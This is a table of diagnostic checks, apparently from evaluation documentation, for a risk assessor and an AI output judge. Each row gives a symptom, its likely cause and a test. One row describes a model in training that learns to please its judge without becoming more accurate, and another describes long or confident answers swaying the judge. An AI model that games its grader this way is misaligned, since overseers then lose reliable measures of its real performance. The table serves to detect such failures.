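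| Assessor | Errors cluster in one topic or among unfamiliar requests | New kinds of input | Label a sample from that topic and measure the assessor on it |
| Assessor | Flagged requests share a few words | Wording mistaken for risk | Reword the requests and run the subject on both versions |
| Assessor | Accepted requests go well, but rejections or complaints rise | Mistaken rejections that nobody sees | Run a random 100 rejected inputs in a safe setting |
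| Assessor | Predictions match the judge's verdicts but not people's | The judge that labelled the records misses some failures | Have people relabel a sample from each topic |
| Judge | The flag rate falls after a subject update | The subject improved, or the judge misses its new errors | Have people label 100 passed outputs |
| Judge | The pass rate rises during training, but accuracy on human labels doesn't | The subject has learned to please the judge | Compare with fresh human labels and a judge not used in training |
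| Judge | Long or confident answers pass more often than their accuracy justifies | Style sways the judge | Restyle rejected wrong answers and judge them again |
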